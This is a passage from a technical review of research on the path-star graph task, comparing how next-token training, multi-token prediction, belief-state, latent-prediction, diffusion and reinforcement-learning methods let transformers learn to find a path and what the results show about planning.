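Frydenlund calls the original claim and conjecture "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". Frydenlund takes the claim to be that failure on such a simple task shows that next-token prediction is insufficient for planning. The conjecture is that the same failure will affect richer tasks, such as writing stories.

"Extremely limited" fits the evidence better than "unfounded". Frydenlund's own baseline confirms that ordinary training fails on the original task, even without overfitting. The successful changes refute the broader conclusion that next-token training can't teach a model to look several steps ahead. Neither side has run an experiment on stories. Frydenlund reasons that if such minor changes make path-star learnable, the problem should be absent or much weaker in complex tasks. This is plausible, since real data often mixes easy and hard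 versions of a problem, but both this argument and the conjecture it disputes rest on analogy.

Nagarajan accepts part of the argument. In the *FAQ*, Nagarajan expects the model to solve the problem if the training data mixes graphs of varying complexity. Compositional tasks need some form of stepwise supervision, and easier examples can provide it. Nagarajan takes path-star to show that a poor training method may waste supervision that the data already contains.

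Frydenlund's analysis lends this some support. With a random target or mixed arm lengths, the first node is still the only label in each example that trains the model to trace an arm. Frydenlund compares this to a language model that learns from only one token per document, and suggests that the scarcity of useful labels makes these two changes less sample-efficient than hiding nodes or training on trees. The model can recover from the cheat, but it needs more examples to make up for the supervision lost to it.

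*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* has also softened its wording. The March 2024 preprint predicted that teacher-forced models would "fail" to generalize on tasks that require looking ahead, and revised text changes this to "struggle". The paper still describes the models' failure on the path-star task as complete.

Both sides therefore agree that models fail on the original task, that the cheat leaves less supervision for learning it, and that easier examples can make up for that loss. Frydenlund blames a badly constructed task, while Nagarajan blames an objective that wastes information. They also disagree about whether the waste matters in practice. More path-star experiments are unlikely to settle that, because it depends on how often real training data lacks the easier examples and how much extra data a model needs when the data includes them.

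### Mixing easy and hard graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested how much a model can learn from a good training mixture. They used more general graphs, in which paths can branch and merge, and the model had to predict only the next node on a path from the start to the goal. It therefore never saw later nodes that it could use to cheat, but it also had no later labels to learn from. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model must search before it can tell which way to go.

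Randomly generated graphs usually have a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them did poorly on harder cases. Saparov and colleagues then built a training set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes, reached near-perfect accuracy on every test set, including star-shaped graphs. Easy examples can thus replace intermediate labels entirely. But this model could read the prompt in both directions, so its success on star graphs doesn't carry over directly to decoder-only models.

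The method also has limits. A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing beyond. Saparov and colleagues found that models had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and that adding parameters did not help. Writing out the search step by step made the task easier to learn, but models still struggled on larger graphs. Frydenlund, who independently noticed the same loss of reliability, reads their results as showing that fewer than 20% of training runs succeeded on balanced graphs with more than 40 nodes. Training on these graphs already included a full range of easier examples, so something besides missing decomposition must limit search on large graphs.

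### Training at a single depth

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, instead removed the easier examples. They trained each model on star graphs of one fixed size and asked it only for the first node. They count each edge from start to target as a step, so m steps in their notation correspond to M = m + 1. The running example has three steps by this count, although two lookups are enough to get from 7 to 8.

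The table gives the greatest depth at which each model did detectably better than chance for at least one of five values of D between 2 and 10.

| Model | Method | Steps | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, without visible reasoning | Three worked examples in the prompt | 7 | 8 |

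The small transformer's success at three steps doesn't conflict with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, although Xu and colleagues present it as contrary. Three steps means M = 4, and the shortest arms in the original experiments had M = 5. At M = 5, the small transformer of Xu and colleagues also failed for every D, even with up to 32 layers. It overfitted, but Frydenlund's baseline shows that training on fresh graphs alone would probably not have made it succeed.

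The larger pretrained models pose more of a challenge to the original result. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B performed at chance on graphs with M = 5. Afterwards it was almost always right for D = 3, 4, 5 and 10, though it still failed for D = 2. GPT-2 large had failed on graphs of this size, but Qwen3-8B learned them from examples of a single depth, with only the first node as a label. Bachmann and Nagarajan had allowed that a model might succeed if pretraining had already taught it some path-finding, and Qwen3-8B could already do slightly better than chance at M = 4. The original failure therefore depends on what a model has learned beforehand.

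The exact depths in the table deserve some caution. A model only had to do detectably better than chance at a given depth, and GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, was far from perfect even at six steps. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, and they fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 examples per setting. They concede that more data might raise the limit.

They also found that models can carry out longer searches than they can learn from scratch. Models fine-tuned on five-step graphs stayed above chance on graphs of up to eight steps, although direct training at six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing. When the fine-tuned models failed on longer arms, they often named a node further along the correct arm. In the running example, this would mean answering 2 instead of 8, as if the model had traced the arm back from 7 and stopped one lookup early. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's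 errors.

Xu and colleagues trained the open-weight Qwen models to write out the nodes from the target back to the first node. After about 20 training updates, the models solved 20-step graphs (M = 21) almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues infer that if similar limits hold outside path-finding, models will have to write out complex reasoning, which would strengthen the case for monitoring AI systems by reading their chains of thought.

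## Which other training objectives and architectures solve the task, and what does that prove?

Easier training examples can supply the missing supervision, and so can changing what the model has to predict on the same graphs. Several groups have changed the prediction task and reached near-perfect accuracy on graphs where ordinary training stays at chance. Some of their methods teach the model to work out the first node before it writes anything, which is what Bachmann and Nagarajan wanted to test. Others let the model write the arm backward, so it doesn't need to work out the first node in advance.

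### The Belief State Transformer

An ordinary decoder-only model turns each prefix of the sequence into a vector and predicts the next token from it. The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues adds a second encoder, which reads from the end of the sequence and turns each suffix into a vector. The output layers receive one vector of each kind and make two predictions, the token after the prefix and the token before the suffix. If f is the vector for a prefix ending at position t, and b is the vector for a suffix starting at position s, the loss is

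−log P_next(xₜ₊₁ | f, b) − log P_prev(xₛ₋₁ | f, b),

averaged over all prefix-suffix pairs with at least one token between them.

In the running example, one pair has the prompt and the start node 4 as its prefix and the final 7 as its suffix. The model must predict 8 as the next token and 2 as the previous one, and finding 2 takes a single backward lookup. In another pair, the suffix is "2 7" and the previous token is 8, which also takes one lookup. The output layers can't access the prompt directly, so f has to contain the information for both lookups. The whole arm is then available in f, and the first node is easy to extract.

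Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the model minimises its loss perfectly, f is a "belief state", a summary of the prefix that contains everything relevant to what follows. One could generate the rest of the sequence from f alone, starting with the last token and working backward. Neither ordinary next-token training nor multi-token prediction guarantees such a summary. The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent will reach the perfect loss.

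At test time the model generates the arm from left to right, with a fixed vector for an empty suffix in place of the backward encoder's output, so it has to predict the first node without access to any of the answer. It solved all three graph shapes that Hu and colleagues tried: D = 2 with M = 5, D = 5 with M = 5, and D = 2 with M = 20. Teacherless training solved only the first. Fill-in-the-middle training, which moves a span from the middle of a sequence to the end and then uses ordinary next-token prediction, did poorly.

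Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the model. Accuracy fell to chance without the backward encoder. It also fell to chance without the previous-token prediction, even though the backward encoder still gave the model access to later nodes during training. Seeing the end of the arm therefore helped only if the model also had to predict backward from it.

The cheat stays available throughout, because many of the prefixes contain correct earlier nodes, but the new loss adds labels that the cheat can't predict. This is good evidence for the version of claim (b) in which the cheat harms learning by absorbing supervision, and it agrees with Frydenlund's finding that a model can learn the task with the cheat still in place.

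### Predicting one extra token

A simpler change has a similar effect. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, gave a transformer k output heads that share the same layers underneath. Head m predicts the token m places ahead, and the loss at position t is

−(1/k) Σₘ log Pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ).

With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token training. At test time, the model uses only the first head and writes one token at a time.

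Unlike teacherless training, this method leaves the correct earlier nodes in the input. But when the model reads the start node 4, the second head must predict 2 before 8 has appeared in the input, so that head can't use the cheat.

On graphs with two arms of five nodes, a model trained to predict one extra token (k = 2) reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while next-token training stayed at 50% for every amount of data. On graphs with five arms of five nodes, with a million examples, next-token training reached 97% on the training graphs and 20% on new ones, while a model with three heads scored 100% on both.

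### How the extra prediction helps

Huang and colleagues then analysed a very small case, with two arms of three nodes and a simplified transformer with two attention layers. Suppose the arms are 4 8 7 and 4 5 6, and the prompt is

4 5 | 8 7 | 5 6 | 4 8 | 7 4

where the last pair gives the target, 7, and then the start, 4. The model has read the final 4 and must produce 8. Two steps suffice:

1. In layer 1, each position retrieves the token just before it. The final 4 retrieves the target, 7. The 7 in the edge "8 7" retrieves 8.
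2. In layer 2, the final position uses its retrieved 7 to find the 7 in the edge list, and reads off the 8 stored there.

The extra head makes the first step easy to learn. The answer is 4 8 7, so at the final 4 this head must predict 7, two tokens ahead. In the simplified model, the head reads directly from layer 1, and the 7 it needs is always immediately before the final 4. The head's loss therefore trains layer 1 to look one position back, regardless of the state of layer 2. Layer 2 then only has to learn to match one 7 with the other.

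Under next-token training, layer 1 receives feedback only through layer 2, which at first averages over every position. The label, 8, appears in the edge list but never just before the final 4. The first updates therefore push layer 1 toward the edge list and away from the target, whereas solving the task requires the opposite.

This part of the proof uses only the loss on the first node, so it doesn't depend on the cheat. That fits the earlier finding that models fail even when they only have to predict the first node. The cheat matters only because, without it, the model could have learned to find the target from the label 7.

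The proof covers a narrow case. Huang and colleagues fix many of the weights in advance and train the two layers one after the other. They calculate only the direction of the first updates under next-token training, so they don't rule out that the model recovers later. Their idealised solution doesn't finish the arm either, because it would write 8 again after writing 8. The proof uses an arm of three nodes, which requires only one lookup, so it doesn't show how a model learns a longer chain.

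Their larger model behaves similarly. When the eight-layer model with three heads chose among five arms, it attended mainly to the target in layers 3 and 4. The next-token model attended mainly to the start node, in layers 7 and 8.

### A graph without the cheat

If multi-token prediction helped only by avoiding the cheat, its advantage should disappear on a graph where the cheat doesn't work. Huang and colleagues tested this with small binary trees, in which every node before the end of the path has two children, so the model has to use the target at each step.

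Next-token training improved with more data and larger models, unlike on star graphs, where it had stayed at 50%. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model.

The first result supports (b), because the later nodes are useful labels once the model can't predict them by copying. The second shows that predicting further ahead has a benefit beyond bypassing the cheat. Both results call for some caution because a tree also changes the computation the model has to learn. Huang and colleagues add that the number of possible trees is finite, so a large model with enough examples might memorise the trees, which could explain some of the improvement in next-token training.

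### Ranking tokens and predicting internal states

Predicting exactly which token comes several places later can be hard. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) propose an easier objective, token-order prediction (TOP), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*. An extra output layer ranks tokens by how soon they will next appear. Frydenlund's loss for ranking future nodes uses the same principle.

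TOP reached 100% on all four graph shapes tested, which had 3 or 5 arms (D) and 3 or 5 nodes per arm (M). On the graphs with M = 3, the next-token baseline scored 33.8% and 19.5%, which is chance level. So ordinary training can fail even when finding the first node takes a single lookup. This fits Huang and colleagues' account, in which the model first has to learn to look at the target, better than an account based only on long chains. With D = 5 and M = 5, however, the baseline scored 0.1%. A model that had learned the cheat would have scored about 20%, so this baseline failed at something more basic, and the gap between it and TOP on that graph is weak evidence about planning.

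*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) introduces NextLat, which adds a prediction about the model's own internal state. A small additional network is trained to take the transformer's final-layer vector at one position and the next token, and predict the vector at the following position. In the example, the vector at 4 and the token 8 must be enough to predict the vector at 8, which in turn supports the prediction of 2. Earlier vectors therefore learn to include information about later nodes. Teoh and colleagues prove that perfect training again produces belief states, without a second transformer. The model doesn't use the additional network when it writes its answer.

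### Diffusion models work backward

A diffusion language model doesn't have to write from left to right. In the masked version, the model learns to restore randomly hidden tokens, as Frydenlund's encoder-only model did. To generate an answer, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) recorded the order in which discrete diffusion models filled in an arm. The models started at the target and worked back toward the start, so in effect they learned the reversed-answer version of the task on their own.

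Two controls support this reading. When Trainin and colleagues asked only for the first node, leaving no later nodes to fill in beforehand, diffusion needed about as many examples as next-token training. When they reversed the answer, next-token training became as efficient as diffusion. The diffusion model also became less accurate as it filled in more nodes per step: with D = 2 and M = 20, it got 99.6% of nodes right at two per step, 75.6% at four and 35.6% at eight. Trainin and colleagues conclude that these models found a shortcut and did not learn to look ahead.

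The order of generation also explains a failure in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*. On graphs with five arms of five nodes, standard masked diffusion reached almost 100% accuracy, though some runs stalled. Block diffusion, which generates blocks from left to right but fills in the tokens within each block in any order, also did better than next-token training. A variant called Jigsaw, which can start with whichever block is easiest but must write each block from left to right, did about as badly as next-token training. Jigsaw solved the task when each block was a single token, which removes the left-to-right constraint.

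The table compares these methods. "Fixed" means that the model sees the same training graphs repeatedly, and "fresh" means that every example is new.

| Method | What changes | Graphs (D, M) | Training data | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP (Zuhri and colleagues) | Extra output layer ranks upcoming tokens | (3, 3), (3, 5), (5, 3), (5, 5) | 300,000 fixed graphs, 30 labels | 100% |
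| NextLat (Teoh and colleagues) | Extra network predicts the next internal state | (2, 10), (5, 5), (7, 7) | 200,000 fixed graphs, 100 labels | Close to 100% |
| Diffusion (Trainin and colleagues) | Model fills in the answer in any order | (2, 5), (5, 5), (10, 5) and others | Up to 50 million fresh graphs | Near-perfect |
| Masked diffusion (*Blockwise Locality*) | Model fills in the answer in any order | (5, 5) | Same as its next-token baseline | Almost 100%, with some stalled runs |
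| Jigsaw (*Blockwise Locality*) | Free choice of block, left to right inside it | (5, 5) | Same as its next-token baseline | Similar to next-token training |

### Next-token training on the whole sequence

Most path-star experiments compute the loss only on the answer. Trainin and colleagues also computed it on the graph description when training the next-token baselines for their diffusion model. These baselines exceeded 95% accuracy on most graph shapes, given up to 50 million fresh graphs. Next-token models failed when trained on the same number of graphs with a loss on the answer alone.

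Accuracy during training rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. Trainin and colleagues interpret the first jump as the model learning to follow single edges. If so, the model learns the cheat first and gets past it only after the plateau. They don't know why predicting a randomly ordered list of edges helps. But this way of computing the loss is closer to how developers pretrain language models, so the result weakens any broad version of claim (a). As the graphs grew, though, next-token models needed far more examples than diffusion models, and on some graphs 50 million were not enough.

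### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no signal to learn from if the starting model never finds a correct path, because every attempt earns the same reward. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) began with a model that almost never succeeded on star graphs. With reinforcement learning alone, reward stayed near zero for about 250 training steps. When they also revised the prompt using written feedback on failed paths, reward began to rise around step 50.

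### Why the scores are not comparable

Two papers got very different results from multi-token prediction on graphs with five arms of five nodes. Huang and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with three heads, while Zuhri and colleagues got 19.5% with four, about what guessing an arm would give. Huang's group used a million training examples and Zuhri's used 300,000, and they also built the heads differently.

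Teoh and colleagues found a similar discrepancy for the Belief State Transformer. Hu and colleagues had generated fresh graphs for every batch, with 50 possible labels, while Teoh and colleagues returned to the original 200,000 fixed graphs and 100 labels. The Belief State Transformer still solved the graphs with (D, M) = (2, 10) and (5, 5) but began to fail at (7, 7), where NextLat stayed close to 100%. Several members of Teoh's team had also worked on the Belief State Transformer, so they had little reason to put it at a disadvantage.

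Training on fresh graphs shows whether an objective can teach the procedure when data is plentiful. Training on a fixed set also tests whether the model can avoid overfitting, which Frydenlund found to be a serious obstacle on this task. NextLat's lead may therefore come from using limited data better, as its designers suggest, rather than from planning better. The number of labels, the model size and the tokens included in the loss also vary between papers, so comparisons across papers are weak evidence.

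### Is path-star a good test of planning methods?

Frydenlund argues that path-star is unsuitable for judging new planning methods. If the main difficulty is reassembling an arm from scattered edges, a new method may succeed only because it helps with that.

The diffusion results strengthen the objection, since those models score almost perfectly without looking ahead. Their freedom to choose an order doesn't help on every task. In *Blockwise Locality*, models trained on next-token prediction learned to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt, while standard masked diffusion failed on the largest version of that problem.

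An increase from chance to 100% accuracy on path-star is also a poor guide to how much an objective improves results on ordinary text. When Teoh and colleagues pretrained models with 1.3 billion parameters, NextLat raised average accuracy on standard benchmarks only from 58.8% to 59.2%. When Zuhri and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, TOP improved most language benchmarks, but on mathematics it raised one score from 53.5% to 55.6% and lowered another from 21.7% to 20.4%.

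Predicting further ahead also helps on tasks other than star graphs, although the size of the gain depends heavily on the task and the set-up. Huang and colleagues tested 3-SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical clauses. With 7 variables and 45 clauses, a model trained on next-token prediction solved 10.4% of problems, and one trained to predict seven tokens ahead solved 87.5%. On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the gain was much smaller, from 60.3% to 64.9%. Teoh and colleagues used a different version of Countdown and found a larger gain, from 33.1% with next-token training to 57.3% with multi-token prediction and 58.7% with NextLat.

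Frydenlund's objection is convincing against using path-star scores to rank planning methods. It is weaker against controlled experiments, such as those that remove parts of the Belief State Transformer, because they test what supervision a model needs and don't depend on path-star resembling real planning. Comparing a new method with a next-token model trained on fresh graphs, with arms of mixed lengths and a loss on the whole sequence, would show much more than beating a baseline already known to score 1/D.
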